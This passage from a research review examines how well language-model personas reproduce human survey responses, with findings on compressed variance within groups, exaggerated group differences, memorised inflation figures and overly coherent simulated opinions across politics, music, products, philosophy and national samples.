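A persona such as "a 45-year-old blind woman" can also narrow the answers. People writing online seldom say who they are. A blind woman who reviews a restaurant may never mention her sight, but an article about blind people will use the word "blind" repeatedly. The label may therefore steer the model towards what others write about the group and away from the variety of things its members write.

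Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) made this argument and tested how models portray identity groups. According to Murthy and colleagues, Wang's team told models to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity living in America. The models misportrayed marginalised groups and flattened the differences among their members, even when the team tried to make the output more diverse, for example by using different temperatures.

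*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* notes that a model's training text comes from the few people who write in public and contains only what they choose to say there.

If labels evoke an outsider's picture of a group, simulated members should be too similar to one another, and some groups should differ too much. Chen and colleagues found exaggerated group differences, which fits this account. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also found them, and found that nearly all synthetic respondents give the same answer to some questions.

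The pattern is less regular than the theory suggests. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups depending on the topic, and different models sometimes distorted the same group's answers in different directions. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, the models' answers showed none of the real differences between groups. Overall, giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups. The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

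SimBench provides similar evidence. When Hu and colleagues asked five leading models about groups defined by a single trait, scores fell by an average of 9.91 points for groups defined by religious practice, 4.97 for political groups and 1.24 for men and women. They chose questions on which the groups differ most, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

There is strong evidence that identity labels distort answers. The distortion plausibly comes from outsiders' writing, but this is harder to establish because a stereotype could equally come from the group's most vocal members or from assistant training. One could test this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one on text by a group's members and the other on text about them.

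### Memorised headline figures

Some survey questions have a published answer. Every month, newspapers report the inflation rate and the average inflation that households expect, and those reports end up in the model's training text. A model asked to answer as a household may repeat the published figure.

Dalloul and Pfeifer's working paper *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?* (2026) compares five models with three surveys of inflation expectations, including the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. In 2020, the median household in that survey and the median simulated household both expected inflation of about 3%. But the real answers ranged from about −25% to +27%, while 95% of the simulated answers from a Llama 3 model fell within a range of two percentage points. Across the surveys, between 44% and 70% of people gave an answer more than three percentage points from the most common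 one, but almost no simulated respondents did. One of the two researchers also describes the study in Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026).

Detailed personas based on census data did not make the answers more varied, and neither did telling the model to ignore events after a certain date or not to look up statistics. Dalloul and Pfeifer concluded that the model was probably retrieving published figures regardless of the prompt, so they tried to remove those figures from the model.

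They used two methods of "unlearning" on a small Llama model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training: it adjusts the model so that it predicts the official inflation series and published survey averages worse. Negative preference optimisation treats those figures as unwanted answers and makes them less likely. Both methods greatly widened the spread:

| | Exactly the commonest answer | More than 3 points away from it |
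|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After negative preference optimisation | 37% | 43% |
| People in the New York Fed survey | | 44% |

Dalloul and Pfeifer then used 30,000 simulated people to repeat a real experiment in which people stated their inflation expectations, read a piece of economic information and stated their expectations again. Before the simulated people received any information, only the gradient-ascent model came close to the human average and spread. The other unlearned model, which had worked in the first test, failed here. The gradient-ascent model was also the only one whose answers shifted differently depending on the information. In its largest subgroup, 80% of the sample, news about past inflation and central-bank policy lowered expectations by roughly as much as it had in people. But the model gave college graduates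 the highest expectations, contrary to the human pattern, so it did not always assign the recovered variation to the right people.

The results do not prove that memorised figures caused the narrow answers. While making the model forget the official figures, Dalloul and Pfeifer also trained it on individual survey data to preserve its other abilities. Individual answers vary widely, so the model could have learned the wider spread from them. Training a copy on the individual data alone would show how much the forgetting contributed.

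Other evidence makes memorisation more plausible. In an experiment by Ali Zarifhonarvar, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Experimental Evidence on Large Language Models* (2024), models with access to relevant economic documents gave less varied inflation expectations than models with irrelevant ones. This doesn't directly show that information stored during training has the same effect. *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, also compared models with the New York Fed survey and found both clustered answers and signs that the data had leaked into training. Memorisation can explain clustering only where the training data included a figure to memorise, so it can't explain similar answers to questions with no published results, such as what students at one university think of a new toothpaste.

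### Whether other methods do the same

Some of the compression would appear with any predictor. In the toothpaste example, the perfect group-mean predictor's predictions have an SD of 4.5, while the real ratings have an SD of 10. The ratio, 0.45, equals the predictor's correlation with the ratings, as it does for every perfect group-mean predictor. Even the best predictions vary less when the available information explains less of the variation in ratings.

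Predicting the most likely answer usually narrows the spread too, because it drops the less common answers within each group. But it can occasionally widen the spread. If the most common answer is 0 in one half of a sample and 10 in the other, every prediction will be 0 or 10, while many real answers lie in between.

Ku and colleagues compared language models with conventional methods using a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Each method except the first in the table predicted a person's answers to 14 questions from their demographic traits and their answers to 28 others. One conventional method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and was trained on about 960 respondents. The language models had no such training, but their prompts included the overall distribution of answers in the population.

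| Method | Exact answers predicted | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Gemma3 | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 | 52.1% | 0.84 |

Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 46.6% of the time, so demographics alone were nearly useless. Two of the three language models kept more variation in answers than the random forest did, and the third, Gemma3, kept slightly less. Similarly, in *Simulating Public Opinion*, Miranda and Balbi (2025) found that a language model predicted individuals' answers in American election data about as well as a random forest did, and came closer to the real distribution of answers on most topics.

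Variance compression is therefore not unique to language models, and a ratio below 1 does not prove that a model has a special defect. But these comparisons do not rule out such a defect in language models. Although the random forest usually reports the answer with the most votes, it also yields a probability for each answer, and drawing from those probabilities would widen its spread. A language model whose draws still fall within two percentage points has a different problem, because its probabilities are too concentrated. The population distributions in Ku and colleagues' prompts may also have prevented this in their models.

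More varied answers are not always more accurate. One question asked people to place themselves on an 11-point scale from Taiwanese independence to unification with China. Answers from gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 had 1.24 and 1.12 times the spread of the human answers, while the random forest's had 0.69 times. But the random forest predicted 56% of the answers exactly, compared with an average of 23% for the three language models.

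## How much variation is lost within groups

A model that fails to reproduce the variation within groups misses most of what a homogeneous sample could reveal. Researchers have measured this loss for political attitudes, moral views, tastes in music and choices between designs. They use several measures of spread, and the same simulated answers can look nearly right on one and badly wrong on another.

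### Measures of spread

The most common measure is the SD ratio, the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one. At a ratio of 0.5, the simulated answers have a quarter of the human variance.

A standard deviation makes sense only when the options have an order. For a choice among three website designs, researchers use normalised entropy instead, which runs from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even split). If there are k options and a share pᵢ of the sample picks option i, it is

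H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k.

One sample can have a higher standard deviation than another but lower entropy. If half of a sample answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, the standard deviation is 2, the largest possible, but the entropy is only 0.43 because nobody uses the three middle options. If the answers are split equally among all five options, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 and the entropy rises to 1.

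Both measures describe one item at a time. A simulated population can have the right spread on every item and still be unrealistic, for example if everyone who supports one policy supports all the others too. Correlations between items show whether, for instance, people who favour higher taxes also tend to favour stricter climate rules. For categorical answers such as yes or no, researchers often use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (one answer fully determines the other) and does not show the association's direction.

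### Attitude surveys

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), an influential early warning, simulated participants in the American National Election Studies. The simulation did well on averages. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the finding that every simulated mean lay within one standard deviation of the human mean. That is a lenient test, since even the averages of the two groups in the toothpaste example are less than one standard deviation apart.

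The simulated answers also varied less than the human ones. When Bisbee and colleagues used demographic traits to predict how warmly people felt towards various groups, the simulated data often led to different conclusions from the human data. Some regression coefficients had opposite signs in the two datasets, so the same trait predicted warmer feelings in one and cooler feelings in the other.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, describe how an accurate total can hide a loss of variation within subgroups. They call a model structurally consistent if it gets the proportions right at every level of detail, from all men down to young, low-income, rural men. Suppose 60% of young men and 40% of older men support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. A model that answers yes for every young man and no for every older man correctly puts support among men at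 50%, but it removes all disagreement within each group. Li and colleagues found both homogenisation and significant inconsistency between levels in GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. But their evidence covers only two questions, both very contentious, and the models are now old.

Bang and colleagues provide newer and broader figures. They used three American surveys: a policy survey of 622 people with 14 questions on subjects from climate to veterans' care, 12 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey with 856 people, and a survey of 1,284 people about federal spending. Each persona gave a real participant's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Google's Gemma 4 and, on the policy survey only, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Every figure in the table is a ratio of the simulated value to the human one:

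| Model and survey | SD within parties | Gap between the parties | Share of variance explained by party | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, policy | 0.91 | 1.84 | 3.18 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3.8, General Social Survey | 0.83 | 1.39 | 2.46 | 2.36 |
| Qwen3.8, spending | 0.87 | 1.55 | 2.74 | 1.58 |
| Gemma 4, policy | 0.56 | 1.76 | 4.30 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4, General Social Survey | 0.63 | 1.56 | 3.21 | 3.23 |
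| Gemma 4, spending | 0.62 | 1.76 | 3.70 | 2.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, policy | 0.41 | 2.23 | 7.56 | 4.65 |

Chance explains little of this. When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratio was 1.00 to 1.04 for the standard deviation within parties and 1.01 to 1.20 for the share explained by party.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the frontier model in the study, was the most extreme on every measure. Its SD ratio of 0.41 within parties means it kept only about 17% of the human variance there. The results show no sign that the problem disappears as models get stronger, but GPT-6.1 Sol is one model tested on one survey. It also gave all of a person's answers in a single reply, while the other two models answered each question separately.

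The total spread can look normal even when the spread within groups is far too small. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions on behalf of 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey. The personas were fairly detailed, with 31 facts: the person's country, nine facts about their life and 21 answers about their values. A regression then split the variance of the answers into a part that these facts explain and a part that they don't. The table gives both parts as percentages of the total human variance:

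| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 19.2% | 61.7% | 46.8% |
| Not explained by the persona | 80.8% | 25.5% | 14.7% |
| Total | 100% | 87.2% | 61.5% |

Gemini's total variance corresponds to an SD ratio of 0.93, which most researchers would accept, but the ratio is only 0.56 for the variance that personas don't explain. For GPT-5-mini, the two ratios are 0.78 and 0.43. In the total variance, exaggerated differences between personas offset much of the variation missing within them.

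Some of the unexplained human variance is noise, because people misread questions and change their minds from one day to the next. But noise can't account for the gap in how much the persona explains, which remained even assuming that half the variance in the human answers was noise.

The loss also differs greatly from question to question. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 simulate the 2,012 participants in the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, using 14 demographic traits per person. The 27 items covered the effects of immigration and whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can ever be justified. The simulated averages missed the human ones by about 0.4 standard deviations. The spread was much less accurate. The simulated standard deviation was smaller than the human one on every item and averaged 0.24 times its size,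 which corresponds to about 6% of the variance.

On eight of the 27 items, every simulated person gave the same answer. For example, all of them rated benefits fraud 1 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, while human respondents gave it an average of 2.51, with a standard deviation (SD) of 2.20. The SD ratio was highest, at 0.70, for answers about homosexuality. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model's answers reflect homosexuality's status as the one moral question on which Singaporeans are openly divided.

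The study mainly compared "slow" sampling, which gives the model one question or a small block at a time, with "fast" sampling, which puts the whole questionnaire into one prompt. Fast sampling took 3 seconds per person instead of 20 and cost half as much, and its average SD ratio was 0.23, practically the same as for slow sampling. This makes it less likely that GPT-6.1 Sol's narrow spread came from answering everything at once, though the two studies used different models and questions.

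### How answers fit together

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that most people form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold a consistent set of views. Simulated people hold consistent sets far too often. In Bang and colleagues' surveys, correlations between opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the simulated samples as among people. Correlations between opinions on the same subject, which tend to go together among people too, were 1.2 to 2.4 times as strong.

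Exaggerated group differences produce part of this excess automatically. Suppose there are only two parties, and two opinions are unrelated among people of the same party. Robinson's equation then reduces to r = ab, where r is the correlation between the opinions, and a² and b² are the shares of variance that party explains in each. If party explains 10% of the variance in both opinions, the correlation is 0.10. If a model raises both shares to 50%, the correlation rises to 0.50.

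*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) found this pattern on a larger scale, comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude items. A single underlying dimension explained a substantially larger share of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. Controlling for the persona traits weakened the links between answers much more in the simulated data than in the human data, as one would expect if the traits were producing those links. The models also missed secondary dimensions, which allow for people who are, for instance, left-wing on taxes and conservative on abortion.

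The participation ratio measures how many independent dimensions a set of answers effectively has. For 15 items, it would be 15 if no items were correlated and 1 if all were perfectly correlated. In the European data, it was 9.7 for people but only 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

Answers that fit together too well are also a problem outside politics. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and a 68-item questionnaire on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They combined six comparisons, of features such as distributions, correlations and reliability, into one score. Real answers from 100 of the 263 people in the human sample scored 0.89, and the best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that generates artificial respondents from other people's answer frequencies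 and correlations, scored 0.82 without using a language model.

Each simulated employee also used too little of the answer scale. A real person's answers across the 68 items had a standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 0.79 for a simulated one. These figures measure variation within one questionnaire, not how much employees differed from each other. In at least half of the cases, a simple classifier given one simulated and one real questionnaire would have picked the simulated one at least 99% of the time.

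Such data can mislead a researcher who analyses them in the usual way. Psychologists check a questionnaire by testing whether items on the same subject correlate, so overly coherent answers make a poor questionnaire look good. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also examined seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences performance through another, that the human data did not support. Four were statistically significant in the simulated data. When they trained a regression on simulated employees and applied it to real ones, its predictions were worse than giving everyone the average.

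Simulated opinions can also be too weakly correlated. In the Singapore study, simulated opinions on ethical questions were slightly too closely associated, but those on immigration were too loosely associated, with Cramér's V on average 0.17 too low under slow sampling and 0.12 too low under fast sampling. This is probably because some immigration items had almost no variation left. For instance, nearly every simulated person agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, and when everyone gives the same answer to an item, that answer can't help predict their other answers.

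### Products, music and designs

Political opinions are a special case because people argue about them in public and parties bundle them together. Nothing comparable organises preferences for products or music, so models might handle them differently.

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* studies about 268,000 people who reviewed products on Amazon. It represents each reviewer's preferences as a list of numbers that gives a position on a map, with similar tastes close together, and places simulated users from two open models on the same map. Some of the simulated users had personas based on a real person's purchase history, which provided much more information than demographics alone. These personas brought the simulated population about 30 times closer to the real one on one measure of distance, but the simulated users still covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the area that the real users covered.

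Simulated users within a group were also far too alike. Their similarity was measured as the cosine between two users' positions, which is 1 when their preferences point in exactly the same direction. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for simulated users and 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users. Yet the models ranked products in the right order 72% to 85% of the time, so a test of individual products would have missed this lack of variation. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the study derived real users' positions from their reviews and simulated users' positions from their responses to a fixed set of products. Real reviews are less orderly, which would tend to make real users appear less similar.

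Ma and colleagues studied music. They used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 participants in a 2012 American survey that asked whether people liked each of 17 genres. Real people liked 24% of the genres on average, and the simulated people liked between 40% and 46%. The results for GPT-4.1 also show why an SD ratio needs an average next to it. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes, so the ratios follow from the percentages:

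| Genre | People who like it | Simulated people who like it | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 0.98 |
| Opera | 10% | 5% | 0.76 |
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 0.39 |

The spread of simulated answers about folk music nearly matches that of the human answers, but only because the model reversed the split, with four in five simulated respondents liking the genre instead of one in five.

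Average correlations can be just as misleading. The simulation linked the wrong genres, even though the average Cramér's V across all 136 pairs of genres was similar in the simulated data (0.247) and the human data (0.264). The strength of the association between two genres in the human data barely predicted its strength in the simulated data (a correlation of 0.06). The association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 in the human data but 0.04 in the simulated data, while the one between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 in the human data but 0.61 in the simulated data.

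The simulated tastes tracked demographics much more closely than real tastes did. With other traits held constant, women in the real survey were 11 percentage points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals. In the simulated data, the gap was about 56 points.

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, found the opposite error, with simulated choices spread too evenly. They collected 29 tests in which organisations had asked a total of 2,073 people to choose between designs such as app screens, layouts and illustrations. They then gave GPT-4.1 the same images and had it make all 78 choices. Normalised entropy averaged 0.86 for people and 0.93 for the model. With two designs, these values correspond to splits of about 72 to 28 and 65 to 35. The three researchers work for UXtweak, whose platform hosted the tests and which therefore has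 an interest in research with real people.

This could also mislead a designer, because a clear favourite may look only slightly more popular than the alternatives. In some tasks the opposite happened, and the model's answers were unanimous where people were evenly divided. The most popular design was the same for people and the model in only 53% of the tasks. A newer model, GPT-5.2, was not significantly better on any of these measures.

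### What decides how much spread survives

The even spread is partly due to how Kuric and colleagues prompted the model. Their main prompt described the whole audience, with its mix of ages, education levels and personalities, and asked for 20 people's answers at once. When they described one person at a time, as most silicon samples do, the average entropy fell from 0.93 to 0.28, which for two designs corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. With one-person prompts, the simulated choices differed significantly from the human ones in 91% of the tasks, up from 44%.

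When a model writes 20 answers in one response, the earlier answers are in its context, so it can vary the later ones. When it answers for one person, it has no earlier answers to vary from and tends to return the most typical choice. Kuric and colleagues think the added variety comes from a general expectation that groups are diverse, not from a better understanding of their members. Two of their other tests support this. The results barely changed when they removed all details about the audience, or when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2. Fast sampling in Singapore didn't increase the spread in this way because each prompt contained many questions but only one person.

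When the model answers for one person at a time, the variation in its answers depends heavily on whether the persona contains a fact that seems relevant to the question. The European personas included how much each person valued following rules, and both models' answers varied more than people's on whether children should learn obedience. Differences between personas alone produced 1.22 times the total human variance on that item. The personas included no value as closely related to interest in politics, and answers to that question varied much less than people's. Gemini made 80% of its simulated people "quite interested" and GPT-5-mini 89%, compared with about a third of real people. Only 0.1% of the simulated people were "not at all interested", compared with 20% of real people.

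Wide variation of this kind comes from differences between personas, so a model that follows its personas more closely doesn't necessarily produce a more humanlike population. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the models that best preserved the order between personas described as high and low on a trait did so by pushing the two groups to opposite ends of the scale. For one Qwen model, the gap between the groups was 13.7 times the typical standard deviation within them. Further training on role-play reduced this ratio to 9.6, but the simulated population then covered even less of the human range.

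Random variation can also bring the spread close to the human level. On the policy survey, Qwen3.8 came closest to the human spread within parties, with an SD ratio of 0.91, while Gemma 4 reached only 0.56. Bang and colleagues also put the same question to the same persona twice. After an adjustment to match the answer percentages in each party, Qwen's test-retest reliability was 52% of the human level and Gemma's was 98%. Much of Qwen's more realistic spread therefore came from simulated people who changed their answers at random, whereas real people differ from one another in fairly stable ways.

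In a homogeneous sample, personas don't differ enough to make up for the missing variation, so the only variation left is between repeated answers to the same prompt. GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 of the European personas, and the variance between runs was 12% of the variance among people that the persona doesn't explain. That is an SD ratio of about 0.35, compared with 0.78 for the same model across the whole sample. Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, so its answers would hardly have varied between runs.

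## Simulating narrow populations

People in a narrow population share a profession, country or political party, but they usually differ in other traits that a persona can include. A model can exaggerate how much these traits matter or make little use of them.

### One profession

Academic philosophers are a good test case because they share a profession but disagree about most of its questions. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, simulated 277 philosophers who had profiles on PhilPeople, an online directory. These philosophers had also posted their positions there on questions from the PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of the profession. The 100 questions range from free will and the existence of God to capital punishment.

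Each persona listed the philosopher's university, the place and year of the PhD, up to five areas of specialisation and up to eight areas of interest. The model accepted, leaned towards, leaned against or rejected a view, and Shi and Haupt coded the answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). They tested six models, plus a version of Llama 3.1 that they fine-tuned on philosophers' answers. They set the temperature to 0, so all the variation had to come from differences between the personas.

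In the table, the SD ratio comes from the average variance per question. The last column shows the strongest correlation between any profile trait, such as specialising in metaphysics, and any philosophical position.

| | Variance per question | SD ratio | Strongest correlation between a trait and a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 0.062 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
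| Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.028 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1, trained further | 0.028 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

On their project page, Shi and Haupt code the answers slightly differently and report a larger loss of variance. Human variance there is 1.8 to 3.6 times that of the models, instead of 1.4 to 2.4 times.

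These SD ratios are less extreme than Singapore's average of 0.24, but much of the simulated variation is between specialisms. GPT-5.1 nearly always gave philosophers of biology the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is essentially a living organism. A simulated sample containing only philosophers of biology would therefore show almost no disagreement on this question. That one specialism accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the model's answers about the view. Among the real philosophers, the strongest link accounts for about a third of the variance, and even this is inflated, because chance contributes a lot to the largest of some 9,000 correlations in a small sample. In the full PhilPapers Survey of 2020, with 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation was 0.29, or about 8% of the variance.

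Some of the simulated links between specialties and views look like word association. In GPT-5.1's simulated data, being a logician had a correlation of 0.89 with accepting logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. Averaged over the models, simulated specialists in ancient philosophy were 69 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. The real gap was 26 points in the full survey and 2 points among the 277.

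The sample has fewer than five specialists for each of the effects that Shi and Haupt call spurious, so it cannot show on its own that a real effect is absent. The full survey is better evidence, and it shows no significant link between philosophy of biology and the biological view, which suggests that this link exists only in the simulations. The link between ancient philosophy and Aristotle is real, but weaker than in the models' output. Philosophers of religion do tend to be theists, as the models predicted. In the full survey 78% of them are, 61 percentage points more than among other philosophers. But GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.88 for this link still allows for few of the 22% who are not.

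Shi and Haupt also examined how answers to different questions were correlated. Six underlying dimensions explained 22% of the variation in the human answers and 28% to 34% in the simulated ones, so the simulated disagreements were simpler. The simulations also mostly failed to reproduce which answers were correlated. Across all pairs of questions, the simulated and human correlations had a correlation of at most 0.16 with each other.

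That last result is weaker than it looks because the average philosopher answered only 19 of the 100 questions. If they skipped questions at random, only about ten people would have answered both questions in a given pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. Even a perfect simulation would score well below 1 on this test. The findings on spread are more reliable because they use about 53 human answers per question.

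### What preference training changed

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama 3.1 with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They built 3,434 pairs from 226 philosophers' answers to the 2009 edition of the survey. In each pair, the preferred answer was the philosopher's position and the rejected answer was its opposite.

The training made the overall pattern of correlations more realistic. A measure of the distance between the human and simulated distributions of correlations fell by 60%, from 0.155 to 0.062. But the answers became more uniform. Average entropy per question fell from 0.662 to 0.605 bits, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher now gave the same answer. On a few questions, though, such as whether there is a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, the answers became much more varied.

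Shi and Haupt suggest three possible reasons for the loss of variety: overfitting, too little training data, or a method that steers the model towards one "correct" position. The mathematics of the method supports the last of these. The 2009 data came without demographic details, so suppose the model cannot tell a view's supporters from its opponents. If a share p of philosophers accept the view, the training loss is smallest when

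odds of accepting after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

The setting β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Shi and Haupt used 0.1, which raises the human odds to the tenth power. With a 60 to 40 split, the human odds are 1.5, which becomes about 58. A model that began at 50% would end up accepting the view 98% of the time. Their short training run probably stopped well short of that, but it pushed the model in that direction.

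### One country

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) shows how much a model can rely on the name of a person's country. Wang drew 685 people, the number available in the smallest national sample, from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and simulated their answers to 42 items on subjects such as trust, immigration, health and happiness. Each persona contained up to 20 facts about the person. The models were Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, small open models from 2024 with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

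For each item, Wang calculated two kinds of correlation. One compares the simulated and real averages of the 30 countries. The other compares people only with others in the same country, where the country's name cannot help. The results for country averages, from Qwen, are:

| What the persona contained | Median correlation of country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
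| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |

All of the improvement came from naming the country. A persona that gave only the country's name did as well as any other, and adding income, education and occupation made the ranking of countries slightly worse.

Wang also gave every simulated person the wrong country and kept the other facts the same. On items whose scale runs in the same direction as the question, the median correlation with the person's real country was 0.56 with the right country named, 0.40 with no country named and 0.34 with a wrong one. The correlation stayed well above zero without a country name partly because a simple classifier could identify the country from the other facts 29% of the time, against 3% by chance.

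Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers never exceeded 0.028, whichever model Wang used and whether the prompt told it to be the person or to predict the person's answers. A regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210. Wang fitted the regression to the same answers it was tested on, which gave it an advantage, but it still shows that the facts contained information the models did not use. When Wang repeated a simulation, 95% of the variance within countries was random variation between runs.

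How well a simulation matches a country's averages is a poor guide to how well it predicts individuals. The correlation between a country's 42 real averages and the simulated ones was 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. Among individuals, the average correlation was 0.014 in Switzerland and 0.077 in Israel, the highest of any country.

The near-zero results may not carry over to larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers depended too much on the personas in simulations of the same European survey. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference. Llama 3.1's answers barely depended on the personas in Wang's study, but in the study of philosophers they produced a correlation of 0.79 between a specialism and a position. The wording of a specialism often resembles one of the answer options, while a person's age or household size seldom does.

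### Pooled scores and unlabelled scales

When all 1,260 country averages (30 countries times 42 items) are pooled, Wang's simulated and real averages correlate at 0.82, but the median correlation for individual items is 0.44. Pooling unlike items inflates the correlation, and these items also use different scales, some from 1 to 4 and others from 0 to 10.

Pooling also hides 11 items on which the model ranked the countries backwards. The worst, at −0.82, was about whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, the scale is reversed, so a low number means strong agreement. For most items, the prompt gave only a range such as "1-5" without saying what either end meant, whereas people in the real survey see a card with labels.

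To check whether the missing labels caused the reversals, Wang reran 22 items with both ends of the scale described in words. Naming the country had improved the ranking on ordinary items and worsened it on reversed ones when the scale showed only numbers. With labels, it improved every ordinary item and eight of the ten reversed items in the main comparison. The model evidently had roughly the right associations with the countries but had misinterpreted the direction of the scale. Labels also raised the median correlation within countries on these items from 0.010 to 0.079, and were the only change Wang tried that improved it.

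Even so, a researcher with survey data from other countries would have done better without a language model. Averaging the data from a country's neighbours gave a median correlation of 0.55 and about a third of the model's error, and came closer than the model to the real averages on 41 of the 42 items.

### Everyone choosing the same option

Newer and larger models can fail in a different way within one country. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) built personas from the demographic traits and values responses of 2,414 Turkish participants in the World Values Survey. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters chose among several reactions to a scenario, separately for each of 40 personas. Özkan then asked the same model directly what percentage of the population would choose each reaction.

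The most popular option received 69% of the choices on average when the model answered person by person, compared with 36% when it estimated the percentages directly. Answers were most concentrated in scenarios with one obviously sensible choice, but they also clustered on matters of taste such as food.

This comparison uses two outputs of the same model, so it does not show how much real Turks would have disagreed. The direct estimates are also an imperfect benchmark because they varied too much on survey questions with known human answers, with SD ratios of 1.26 to 1.37 across three models. Ordinary simulated answers varied too little, with ratios of 0.40 to 0.56.

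A simulation of a past national election can be checked against the official result. Özkan left party preference out of the personas and had the model predict each person's vote from the rest of the persona. The largest party won 42.6% of the vote in the election but 88.0% in the simulation. According to Özkan, supporters of two ideologically distinct parties had given nearly the same answers about values, so the model could not tell them apart from their personas. A model that picks the most likely party for each of these people assigns almost all of them to the leading party. When the model was asked directly for the vote shares, its estimates were close to the official result, but Özkan attributes this to the model having memorized the result of a well-known election.

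The personas had some effect on behaviour. In a flight-booking task with 60 simulated travellers, another model chose the cheapest ticket 80% of the time. It paid for more comfort in 32% of cases with high-income personas and in 7% with middle-income personas.

### Party labels and rare groups

When simulating American political opinions, models rely most on party. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft from January, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared answers simulated by a range of models with those of more than 17,000 Americans to 30 policy questions in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. They fitted regressions predicting opinions from personal traits, once on the real answers and once on the simulated ones. The models relied heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits correctly.

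When everyone in a sample belongs to the same party, a model has little information to work with, and it may also represent that party inaccurately. Every model in the draft estimated support for policies less accurately among Republicans than among Democrats. GPT-5 mini's median error was 19 percentage points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 33 and 20.

Advocates of simulation often suggest using it for groups that are hard to survey. Shor and colleagues conclude that it works worst for exactly these groups, such as Black Republicans. They report results for such small groups only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model:

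| Group | People | Average error in support (points) | Issues with the correct majority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

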